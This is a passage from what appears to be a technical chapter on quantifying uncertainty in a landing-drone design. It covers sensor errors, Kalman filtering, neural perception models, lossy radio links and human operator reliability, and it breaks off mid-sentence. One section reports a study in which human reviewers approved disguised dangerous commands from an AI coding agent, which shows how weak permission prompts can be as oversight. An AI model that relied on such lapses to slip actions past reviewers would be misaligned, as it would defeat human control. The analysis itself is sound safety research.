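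Measuring how the miss rate varies with conditions takes much more data than measuring the overall rate. Suppose 10 of the 100 approaches to obstructed pads took place in fog, and the camera missed 3 obstructions in fog and 2 in clear air. The exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is then 6.7% to 65% in fog and 0.3% to 7.8% in clear air. Fog probably raises the miss rate, but ten approaches are too few to estimate precisely by how much.

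Gammelli and colleagues warn that systematic and random errors become harder to tell apart once a robot moves through a changing environment. Steel in a building can make a good compass useless indoors. A sonar sensor may have small, symmetric errors until its signal hits a material whose reflections make distances look too long. An engineer who tested either sensor only in a laboratory would probably choose the wrong distribution for its errors.

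### What an alarm means

When the camera reports "obstructed", the drone needs to know how likely it is that something is really there. This is not the same as the 95% of obstructions that the camera detects. With f for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(obstructed | alarm) = q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f].

In a million approaches, 20,000 pads are obstructed, and the camera detects 19,000 of them. It also raises 29,400 false alarms over the 980,000 clear pads. Therefore, only 19,000 of the 48,400 alarms, or about 39%, correspond to a real obstruction. The camera reports "clear" 951,600 times, and 1,000 of these pads, about 0.1%, are obstructed.

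The 39% depends on how often pads are obstructed as well as on the camera. It rises from 24% to 57% as q goes from 1% to 4%, the designers' range. At the pad behind the supermarket, where q was 10%, an alarm from the same camera would be right 78% of the time.

False alarms raise the number of questions the operators get from 19,000 to 48,400 per million approaches. Most of the pictures they see show a clear pad. Since a tenth of the exchanges get lost, false alarms also add 2,940 diversions.

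A second alarm from a new picture would raise the probability of an obstruction from 39% to about 95% if the two pictures' errors were independent. But if a dark stain caused the first alarm, the second picture will show the same stain, so a second alarm would add almost no evidence of an obstruction.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the most common way to combine successive readings of a quantity such as height. It stores an estimate and its variance, which is the square of the estimate's standard deviation, and updates both with each reading.

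1. Predict the height at the next reading from the drone's motion, and increase the variance to allow for wind. Suppose the prediction is 10 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the variance is P = 0.16.
2. Compare the prediction with the sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 10.5 metres, a difference of 0.5, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, so its variance is R = 0.09.
3. Calculate how much weight the reading deserves, K = P/(P + R) = 0.64. A noisier sensor would get less weight, and a less certain prediction would give the sensor more.
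4. Move the estimate by that share of the difference, to 10 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 10.32 metres. The new variance is (1 − K)P = 0.0576, a standard deviation of 0.24 metres.

The combined estimate is more certain than the prediction or the reading alone. If a reading does not arrive, the filter can keep the prediction.

The Kalman filter gives the exact Bayesian answer if the motion and the readings follow linear equations and all the noise is Gaussian, has zero mean and known variance, and is independent from step to step. The equations for real robots are often nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter replaces them with linear approximations around the current estimate, and the unscented Kalman filter passes a few chosen points through the original equations. Both still describe the belief by a single Gaussian. If the height sensor might be measuring either the pad or the roof beside it, a single Gaussian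 may put the estimate between the two heights, where there is no surface.

The formula for the new variance contains no readings, so the filter's calculated uncertainty shrinks at the same rate whether the readings are right or wrong. Suppose the drone hovers in still air with the biased sensor that reads half a metre too high. After 100 readings, the filter's standard deviation is about 0.03 metres, but its estimate is wrong by about 0.5 metres. The filter can treat the bias as another unknown and estimate it, but only if a second source, such as a laser rangefinder, shows the first sensor's error.

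### Several frames in a row

The drone decides from a single picture on each approach. Suppose its designers consider taking three pictures and asking the operator if any of them shows an obstruction. If each picture has an independent 5% chance of missing, all three miss with probability

0.05³ = 0.0125%.

But suppose fog is present in 10% of landings and raises the miss rate to 32%, against 2% otherwise. The average is still 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. The chance of three misses in a row is now

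0.1 × 0.32³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.33%,

roughly 26 times as much. Nearly all of these triple misses happen in fog, where a miss in one picture makes a miss in the next more likely.

Taking three pictures instead of one would still cut the miss rate from 5% to 0.33%. It would also raise the false-alarm rate, to about 8.7% if false alarms were independent. It would be a mistake to guarantee a miss rate of 0.0125%, because that figure assumes that misses are independent.

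Even 0.33% may be too low, because the calculation treats the three pictures as independent once we know whether there is fog. Whether that is reasonable depends on what causes the errors. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception in automated driving, discusses a system that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. One can treat the errors as independent given that it is raining if rain causes them, but not if the car's reflective surface does, because the surface stays the same in every frame.

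The error from assuming independence grows with the number of frames. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its software stops tracking the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each frame had a 5% chance of one, the probability of fourteen in a row would be about 6 in 10 billion billion. With the drone's fog figures, it would be about 1 in 85 million, which is about 19 billion times as likely.

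Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gave a similar result. When a car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

The designers can avoid the problem by counting whole approaches instead of pictures. To show with 95% confidence that all three pictures miss the obstruction on fewer than 0.5% of obstructed approaches, they would need about 600 such approaches without a triple miss. They could use fewer if they tested mainly in fog and already knew how often fog occurs.

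### Putting a neural network's errors into the loop

Nobody can write down a formula for when a neural network will misread a picture, but one can count its mistakes on labelled test images. A confusion matrix C records these counts, with a row for each true class and a column for each class the network reports. Dividing each count by the total of its row gives a probability:

P(report j | true class k) = C[k, j] / (sum of row k).

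*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method that puts these probabilities into a model of the whole loop. The engineer first models the system as if perception were perfect. DeepDECS then adds the network's report as a separate variable. The model still tracks the true value, but the controller can react only to the report. Software searches for controllers that meet the safety requirement in this model.

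In Calinescu and colleagues' first example, a simulated robot travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving machine. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait. The researchers collected 12,000 simulated data points, half of them collisions, and kept 20% for testing. Collisions did not have to be this common in operation, because only the error rates for each true class go into the matrix. The frequency of collision courses is a separate number in the model, like q for the drone.

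The robot's journey had to be collision-free with probability at least 0.75. DeepDECS also checked each prediction as the robot moved, for example by testing whether the network's adjusted confidence was at least 0.8. Predictions that passed were right more often, so the controller could treat the others more cautiously. Two such checks produced controllers closer to those possible with perfect perception.

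Calinescu and colleagues then ran the controllers in simulated journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The results came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer, which is good evidence that the model was built correctly. But the same simulator produced the training data, the test data and the journeys, so the experiment could not show whether the error rates would hold for a real robot.

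TaxiNet is a network from an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a camera picture. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tested it in 30-second simulated runs, with the requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, instead replaced the camera and the network with confusion matrices from 11,108 images. This is their matrix for the heading, with the counts converted to percentages:

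| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The published model is small enough to follow by hand for two steering decisions. An aircraft on the centre line and heading straight turns right unnecessarily about 27% of the time, mostly because the network reports that it is heading left. The turn leaves the aircraft right of the centre line and heading right, and a second right turn would take it past the permitted angle of 35 degrees. From that position, it turns right again about 3.7% of the time, mostly when the network reports that it is on the centre line and heading left. The chance of exceeding the limit by the second decision is therefore about 1%.

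Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check on the network's internal values, which 82.1% of the images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures in a row. When the error rates are those for images that pass, the 1% falls to about 0.4%. With a limit of ten failures, as in their published code, the chance of giving up at any one decision is about 3 in 100 million.

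Both figures assume that errors are independent from one picture to the next, which was false for the drone in fog. Consecutive pictures of a taxiway look much alike, so low sun that makes one image fail the check will probably make the next one fail too. If a heading that the network misreads as left stays misread at the next decision, the 1% figure for the system without the check rises to about 9%.

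The counts are also uncertain, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure. Within two hours, the software could do this only for a very short run. They also left out transitions that never appeared in the data. The network reported "right" for none of the 2,101 images with a left heading, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

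*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) constructs an MDP with interval probabilities and proves that, with high probability, the model is conservative. It applies the method to automatic braking in the driving simulator CARLA, using both an artificial detector and YOLO11, a neural object detector.

### Bounds on the size of an error

A confusion matrix treats all errors within a class as equal. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which also analyses TaxiNet, counts an aircraft as centred if it is within 1.6 metres of the line. A model with these classes cannot be used to check the 1.5-metre requirement.

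Conformal prediction bounds the size of the next error without assuming a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. It sorts N measured errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound, where α is the accepted probability that the next error exceeds it. With 99 errors and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th error. The method assumes that the next error is exchangeable with the measured ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank, so it is no larger than the 95th measured error with probability at least 95%.

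The errors within one drive are not exchangeable, because each depends on what happened before. One remedy is to compute a separate bound for every time step and divide α among the steps. For a drive of 90 steps and α = 5%, each step gets about 0.056%, and the method needs at least 1,799 recorded drives to give any bound. Newer methods treat each drive as one unit and adjust the bounds over time.

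The size of a sensor error often depends more on where the system is than on how much time has passed. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that TaxiNet's vision errors caused safety violations mainly near the edges of the runway. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), Waite, Geng and colleagues therefore let the bound on perception error vary with the system's state.

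Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Their method divides the possible states into regions, gives each region its own error bound and splits α among them. Software then computes every state the system could reach if its perception errors stayed within these bounds. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

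They first tested it on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, with a network that estimates the car's position from a picture. Of 4,000 simulated drives, they used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions, the reachable sets had a total width of 4.36, about 21% less than the 5.51 for the best version of a time-based method. The bounds held throughout 95.2% of the test drives, close to the target of 95%. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48, and with only two regions the result was much worse than the time-based one.

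In the second test, a model racing car used laser distance measurements to take a corner. The total area of the reachable sets was almost the same for both methods, 2.456 against 2.469 square metres. The new method proved that the car stayed about 21 centimetres from the walls, one centimetre more than the time-based method could prove. State-dependent bounds seem worth trying when errors vary strongly with position, but two simulated systems are not enough to predict how much the bounds would help elsewhere.

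### Whether test images represent operation

All these methods rely on test data that resemble what the sensor will encounter in use. Păsăreanu and colleagues state explicitly that their images must be independent samples from the distribution the aircraft will encounter, and that this distribution must not change. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that their test set is representative. A critic can object that this assumption excludes much of the problem, since perception is most likely to fail in conditions missing from the test data.

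Geng and colleagues partly answered this by blurring the images in the valley experiment after training the network on clear ones. The bounds held about as often as they should, which shows that conformal prediction can give valid bounds for a network working outside its training conditions. But the images were blurred in both the drives used to compute the bounds and the test drives, so the experiment does not show what happens if the blur first appears after the bounds are fixed.

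One way to answer the objection is to measure the error rate in each condition separately and weight it by how often that condition occurs in operation. Suppose only 1% of the drone's test pictures showed fog. The overall miss rate in the test would be 2.3%, but weighting fog at its true share of 10% would give the correct 5%. At a coastal pad with fog on 30% of landings, the same miss rates with and without fog would give 11%. This works well for conditions that designers have identified and tested enough, but the earlier example with ten foggy approaches shows how uncertain the rate for a rare condition can be.

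The designers can also restrict the conditions in which the drone operates. A miss rate of 32% gives a crash probability of 0.75% for a landing in fog, which is above the limit. If the drone diverted whenever there was fog, the remaining landings would have a miss rate of 2% and a crash probability of 0.16%. The drone would then need a fog sensor, which would have misses and false alarms of its own.

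Neither reply helps with an obstruction that nobody thought to test. If the 100 test approaches used only boxes and bins, the range of 2% to 12% may not apply to a sleeping dog. The designers can look for such gaps by collecting pictures from real deliveries, but pictures of missed obstructions are hard to find. An operator who looks at the picture can spot a false alarm, but a missed obstruction raises no alarm, so somebody has to inspect pads that the camera reported as clear. Only about 0.1% of those pads are obstructed, so inspectors would need to visit about 950 of them, on average, to find one miss.

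## Modelling lossy channels

When the drone's camera reports an obstruction, the picture has to reach the operator, and the answer has to get back while the drone is still waiting. The designers represented every possible failure of this exchange with one number, l = 0.1, the probability that the exchange is lost. To decide whether one number is enough, they need to know what else can happen to a message on the link and whether losses occur singly or in runs.

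### Turning other faults into losses

| Fault | What happens to the operator's "yes" | Usual protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | It never arrives | Send it again | Loss, if the link stays down |
| Delay | It arrives after the situation has changed | A time limit | Late answers count as lost |
| Reordering | It refers to an old picture but arrives after a newer question | A number on each question and answer | The drone discards answers to old questions |
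| Corruption | Noise changes its content | A checksum, which reveals most changes | Damaged answers count as lost |
| Jamming | Somebody drowns it out on purpose | A change of frequency | Losses at moments the attacker chooses |

These protections turn most of the faults into losses. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, also treat a significant delay as a loss, because data must arrive in time to be useful for control. The value of l therefore depends on how long the drone waits. If 4% of answers never arrive and another 6% take more than ten seconds, a drone that waits ten seconds has l = 10%. Waiting longer would lower l, but the drone might then land based on an older picture.

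A link without checksums or message numbers can fail in worse ways. Voice radio has neither, which is one reason nobody noticed the blocked transmission near Washington.

The loss rate of an exchange can also differ greatly from that of its packets, the small units in which a network carries data. Suppose a picture takes 50 packets and the link loses 0.2% of packets independently, with no retransmission. The whole picture arrives with probability 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90.5%, so almost one picture in ten is incomplete. If the same number of packets went missing in runs of ten, only about 1.2% of pictures would lose any packets.

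### Four models with the same average

Engineers use four main models of loss.

- With independent losses, every message has the same chance of getting lost, whatever happened to the one before.
- The Gilbert-Elliott model has a good state and a bad state, and the link switches between them at random. In the simplest version, the good state delivers every message and the bad state loses every message.
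- A cap on consecutive losses says nothing about probabilities but assumes that the link never loses more than, say, three messages in a row.
- An adversary with a limited budget can block any messages it likes, up to a maximum such as 10 in every 100. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, study control under attacks on communication.

All four are compatible with an average loss of 10%, but they disagree completely about five particular messages in a row.

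| Model | Probability that all five get lost |
|---|---|
| Independent losses | 0.1⁵ = 0.001% |
| Gilbert-Elliott, leaving the bad state with probability 0.2 per message | 0.1 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.1% |
| At most three losses in a row | 0% |
| Adversary who can block 10 in every 100 | 100%, if it picks those five |

In the Gilbert-Elliott calculation, the link is in the bad state for the first message with probability 0.1 and must then stay there for the next four. If p is the probability of leaving the good state and r the probability of leaving the bad one, the average loss is p/(p + r). With r = 0.2, an average loss of 10% requires p ≈ 0.022. The link then works for about 45 messages at a time and fails for about five.

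Bursts make immediate retries much less useful. If losses are independent, two attempts both fail 1% of the time. On the Gilbert-Elliott link, they both fail 8% of the time, because the second attempt usually falls in the same burst. If the sender waits ten message intervals before retrying, the figure drops to about 1.7%. A drone can hover for a few intervals before retrying, provided it keeps enough battery to divert.

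A log of numbered messages shows which model fits better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are missing, in 20 separate runs. The link recovered 20 times in 100 chances, so the estimate of r is 20%, with an exact 95% interval of about 12.7% to 29.2%. The total number of missing messages is not enough to estimate r. With bursts like these, 1,000 consecutive messages also give an estimate of the average loss that is only about as precise as one from 125 independent messages.

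A cap on consecutive losses is the most convenient model for a proof, because it limits how far an error can grow before the next message arrives. If an error grows by 20% per step, for example, five missing messages turn 20 centimetres into about 50, before counting any new disturbances. But radio links rarely have such a cap. On the Gilbert-Elliott link above, about one burst in 87 lasts for more than 20 messages. The designers can still use the cap if the drone switches to its fallback as soon as the link exceeds it. The proof then covers normal operation until the switch, and the designers have to show separately that the fallback is safe.

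### How many measurements an estimate needs

The drone's question to the operator is a single exchange, but other systems depend on a steady stream of measurements. For example, a remote computer may balance a robot using readings sent by radio. Sinopoli and colleagues asked how many of these readings can be lost before the computer's estimate of the robot's state becomes useless.

They used a Kalman filter, which keeps its prediction whenever a reading fails to arrive. Suppose the system has one dimension and an error in the estimate grows by a factor a > 1 at each step without a reading. The expected squared error then grows by a² per step, plus some new noise. If each reading arrives independently with probability λ, the chance that exactly the last j readings are missing is λ(1 − λ)ʲ. The long-run average of the squared error is therefore finite only if the sum

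λ[1 + a²(1 − λ) + a⁴(1 − λ)² + …]

is finite. Each term is a²(1 − λ) times the one before, so this factor must be below 1, which means

λ > 1 − 1/a².

If the estimation error grows by a factor of a = 1.2 per step without measurements, more than about 31% of the readings must arrive to keep the average squared error bounded. For a = 2, more than 75% must arrive. Below this critical probability, long gaps are still rare, but the squared error grows with the length of a gap faster than the probability of the gap shrinks. In one simulation by Sinopoli and colleagues, a was 1.25, which gives a critical probability of 36%, and the estimation error was much larger when 30% of readings arrived than when 40% did. Systems whose errors die out without measurements have no such threshold.

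For systems with several dimensions, Sinopoli and colleagues could generally give only upper and lower bounds on the critical probability. In *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) later computed its value for a much wider class of systems.

Censi (2009) argues in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* that the threshold depends on which average one takes, although the word "critical" suggests that the system works above it and fails below it. The average size of the error, without squaring, stays finite if λ > 1 − 1/a, a threshold of only about 17% for a = 1.2 and 50% for a = 2. Other ways of averaging the uncertainty give different thresholds or none.

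Censi's objection matters for safety because a designer usually wants to know how often the error exceeds some limit. Suppose a robot with a = 1.2 falls over if ten readings in a row go missing. If 35% of readings arrive, which is above the critical probability, the last ten are all missing about 1.3% of the time, which could easily be too often. If 25% arrive, which is below the critical probability, this happens 5.6% of the time, which is worse but hardly a different kind of behaviour. A landing lasts only a limited number of steps, so its expected squared error is always finite.

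Bursts change the condition itself. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, analyse the same filter with the two-state model. In one dimension, the expected squared error stays bounded only if

a²(1 − r) < 1,

where r is again the probability of leaving the bad state. The probability p of entering it does not appear. For a = 1.2 and r = 0.2, the left side is 1.152, so the expected squared error has no bound, although the link delivers 90% of the readings. It would have no bound even if the link delivered 99%, as long as the bursts were equally long. With independent losses, 31% would have been enough.

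Sending readings more often may therefore help less than the first formula implies. Suppose an error doubles every second. With one reading per second, a is 2 and 75% of readings must arrive. With ten per second, a is about 1.07 per reading, and about 13% would be enough if losses were independent. But if a building causes each burst by blocking the signal for five seconds on average, ten times as many readings fall into each burst. The probability r drops from 0.2 to about 0.02 per reading, and the expected squared error still has no bound.

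In several dimensions, stability can depend on both p and r, and a system that fails a simple test may still be stable. For one two-dimensional example with r = 0.65, an earlier test guaranteed stability only up to a long-run loss of about 5.8%. A simple test by Wu and colleagues raised this to 25.3%, and their full test placed no limit on p.

### When commands get lost too

A remote controller's commands to the motors can also be lost. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) compares links that acknowledge each command with links that do not.

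With acknowledgements, the controller knows which commands took effect. Engineers can then design the estimator and the controller separately, and in one dimension measurements and commands must each arrive with probability above 1 − 1/a². Without acknowledgements, the controller cannot tell whether the motors carried out its last command, so every command it sends adds to its uncertainty about the state. The two requirements become linked. If γ is the probability that a measurement arrives and ν the probability that a command does, stability requires

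a²(γ + ν − 2γν) < γ + ν − γν.

If both probabilities are equal, each must exceed about 47% instead of 31% for a = 1.2, and about 86% instead of 75% for a = 2. This formula assumes independent losses and exact measurements. Schenato and colleagues add that the two types of link perform about equally well at moderate loss rates, so the simpler link without acknowledgements can still be a good choice.

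Acknowledgements travel over the same unreliable network. Garone, Sinopoli and Casavola show in *LQG Control Over Lossy TCP-like Networks With Probabilistic Packet Acknowledgements* that if some are lost, the best command is no longer a linear function of the available information, which makes it much harder to compute.

Putting the controller next to the motors avoids lost commands. Schenato and colleagues simulated a two-link robot arm balancing upright and found a smaller bound on the control cost for a controller at the motors than for a remote one. They conclude that placing it there is always more effective when possible, but their own stability conditions suggest an exception. In their comparison, a measurement has to cross two network links to reach a controller at the motors. If each link delivers half its messages, only 25% of measurements arrive, which is below the 31% needed when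 a = 1.2. The remote controller receives 50% of measurements and gets 50% of its commands through, so both rates are high enough. A computer between the two links could remove this exception by forwarding its latest estimate instead of the raw measurement, so that one successful message would make up for earlier losses.

The motors also need a rule for steps in which no command arrives. They can repeat the last command or apply no correction, which means staying at the normal setting (for a hovering drone, enough thrust to stay in the air). Schenato and colleagues tried both rules in 10,000 simulated runs of a one-dimensional system with a = 1.2, in which half the commands arrived. Applying no correction performed better and depended less on the exact tuning of the controller. However, Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, found that each rule performs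 better in some cases, even for simple one-dimensional systems.

### Measuring the drone's link

The landing drone keeps its flight controller on board, so only the exchange with the operator depends on the radio. Its designers tested 100 exchanges at each of ten sites, several minutes apart so that one burst of losses would not affect many of them. A computer at the operator's desk answered automatically, because a person might not answer a question that had arrived. The drone counted an exchange as lost if it received no valid answer within its time limit.

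The ten sites lost 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 and 30 exchanges, a total of 100 out of 1,000, which gives the point estimate of 10%. The exact 95% interval, about 8.2% to 12.0%, assumes that every exchange had the same chance of getting lost. The site with 30 losses, which lies between tall buildings, clearly does not fit that assumption, so the designers use the spread between sites to set the range for l at 5% to 30%.

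This range is less well supported than those for gusts, obstructions and the camera. It covers the loss rates observed at ten sites, but 30 losses in 100 exchanges are consistent with a true rate of up to 40% at 95% confidence, and the next site may have a higher rate. Network traffic, new buildings and the drone's height could also change the rate. Whether the designers need better data depends on what the drone does when it receives nothing.

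### What the drone does when it hears nothing

The drone diverts on silence, and at the designers' point estimates its crash risk from obstructions on the pad is about 0.12%. Suppose instead that it landed when no answer came. This is a tempting design, because most of the camera's alarms are false, and diverting after each lost exchange sends 4,840 drones per million approaches to the other site. The risk would then be

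q[m + (1 − m)(l + (1 − l)e)] ≈ 0.31%.

The 1,900 drones per million approaches that now divert after a lost question about a real obstruction would all crash instead.

Adding gusts gives the total crash probability for different loss rates:

| Exchanges lost | Divert on silence | Land on silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22% | 0.31% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 0.41% |
| 30% | 0.21% | 0.78% |
| 100% | 0.20% | 2.1% |

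At the point estimate of 10% for the loss rate, both designs meet the 0.5% limit. A drone that lands when it gets no reply exceeds the limit once the link loses more than about 15% of exchanges, so its designers would need a reliable upper bound on l and could not use the site between the tall buildings. A drone that diverts instead has a crash probability of at most 0.22% at any loss rate. Its crash probability is highest when the link is perfect, because operators wrongly approve 1% of the obstructions they are asked about, and a lost exchange prevents that mistake.

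The same bound holds if the losses come in bursts or if a jammer chooses them. A jammer could force the drone to divert on every alarm, which would ruin the delivery service, but could not make it land on an obstruction. With the other design, a jammer who blocked every exchange could raise the crash probability to 2.1%.

This assumes the other site is safe. If it were obstructed 2% of the time and the drone landed there without looking, a higher loss rate would do harm even for a drone that diverts. Suppose operators approve every landing after a false alarm if the exchange gets through. Raising l from 5% to 30% would then prevent about 48 wrong approvals per million approaches, but it would also divert another 7,350 drones from clear pads, and about 147 of those would land on an obstruction at the other site. A long outage could also send many drones there at once, where they would obstruct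 one another.

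## Predicting the responses of human operators

When the drone's designers tested the radio link, a computer at the operator's desk answered every question, but in service a person has to answer them. The operator may miss a question, take too long over it, answer wrongly, or have many other questions waiting. Designers can measure each of these problems separately, and each has a commonly used model.

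| Part of the response | Usual model | Consequence for a drone that diverts on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the request | A probability of detection, which may fall over a shift | An unseen question ends in a diversion |
| Time to answer | A skewed distribution of response times | A late answer ends in a diversion |
| Correctness | An error rate, or a model of noisy choice | A wrong "yes" can cause a crash |
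| Number of requests | A queue | A long queue ends in diversions |

Because the drone diverts when it receives no reply, slowness and overload lead to missed deliveries but not to crashes on the pad. Inattention is harmless only if the operator doesn't reply. An operator can also press "yes" without looking, and a time limit can't prevent that.

### Noticing

Researchers began to study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, during the Second World War, because sonar operators were missing faint signs of submarines towards the end of a watch. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, trace this research from the war to modern cockpits. They also describe complacency, a term researchers use to explain why people miss more of an automatic system's failures when the system is more reliable. Making a system more reliable may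 therefore make its operator worse at noticing failures, so a detection rate measured with the old system may not hold for the new one.

Some of the most recent evidence comes from Claude Code, an AI programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. This suggests that users read the plans but approve commands without reading them. However, the approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approve. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

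Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

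Anthropic used the study to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Those who reached 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start, which could explain part of the decline over a session. Even so, the true refusal rate would have to be several times higher than the measured rate for such approvals to be a reliable safeguard.

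If the drone's operators approved obstructed pads as often as these testers approved dangerous commands, the crash probability would be 1.7%. The operators have more reason to look than the testers did, because about 39% of the camera's alarms are real. If a regulator required a person to approve every landing, only 2% of the pictures would show an obstruction. That rule would make the drone safer only if operators wrongly approved fewer than about 6.5% of obstructed pads.

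### Answering in time

Response times cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few very slow responses stretch the distribution to the right. Engineers often model these times with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution. If the median response takes 4 seconds and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.6, the average is 4.8 seconds and about 6% of responses take more than 10 seconds. A time limit must be about 16 seconds to cover 99% of them.

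A single figure for the response time does not show these slow answers. This matters most in a system where a lack of response is dangerous, such as an aircraft whose pilots have to act.

### The pilots assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser on its tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from this sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

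*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) examines how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS activated wrongly. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Based on these assumptions, which were consistent with the FAA's guidance, Boeing classified the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

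According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, federal guidelines take "immediately" to mean within four seconds. But a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the failure in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that the test data dated from 2012 and that the outcome appeared in six internal reports.

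A single slow response in a test does not show how often pilots respond slowly. With the invented distribution above, about one response in sixteen would take more than ten seconds, even though the typical response took four. The test did show that four seconds was not an upper limit. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing had determined in its own hazard assessments that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. The failure's severity class therefore depended on the assumed response, and that class determined how much protection the design needed.

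Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but the test was too easy. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but left out the sensor fault that might cause this movement. In the real failures, the same false reading also made the control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment had considered how these alerts together would affect pilots. Boeing had therefore measured responses to a situation that this sensor fault could not produce. A list of separate error rates leaves out this kind of shared cause, where one fault creates both the emergency and the distractions.

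Three crews faced the fault, and each responded differently:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. He switched it on again, the problem returned, and he switched it off for good. They landed safely. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, had recognised what was happening.
- On the flight that crashed, the Lion Air crew countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.
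- The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the trim soon after the second movement, as the procedure required. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before the crash, the flight data suggest that the trim was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

All three crews noticed a problem and tried to counter it, but none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. A model that recorded only whether pilots reacted would have classified all three responses as successes. The NTSB stressed that its findings concern the assumptions, and it left the assessment of the pilots' actions to other investigators.

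After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots more detailed instructions. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told a hearing that the FAA had concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow the instructions and react within ten seconds. He called this assumption "tragically wrong". The Ethiopian crash alone doesn't disprove the 99% figure, but even one failure per hundred crews is a high rate when failure may destroy the aircraft.

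The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that it develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A study by the FAA and the industry had said in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but certification still did not require them.

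### Giving the right answer

The simplest model of a wrong answer is an error rate, like the designers' estimate that operators wrongly approve e = 1% of the obstructed pads they are asked about. In signal detection theory, this rate depends on how well a person can distinguish clear pads from obstructed ones and how readily the person says "obstructed". If an operator's impressions of clear and obstructed pads follow two normal curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart, an operator who wrongly approves only 1% of obstructed pads will refuse about 25% of the clear ones. If the company complains about the diversions and the operator becomes more lenient, refusing only 9% of clear pads, e rises to 5%, even though the operator can distinguish the pads as well as before.

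A noisy-rational model assumes that people usually choose the better option, and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

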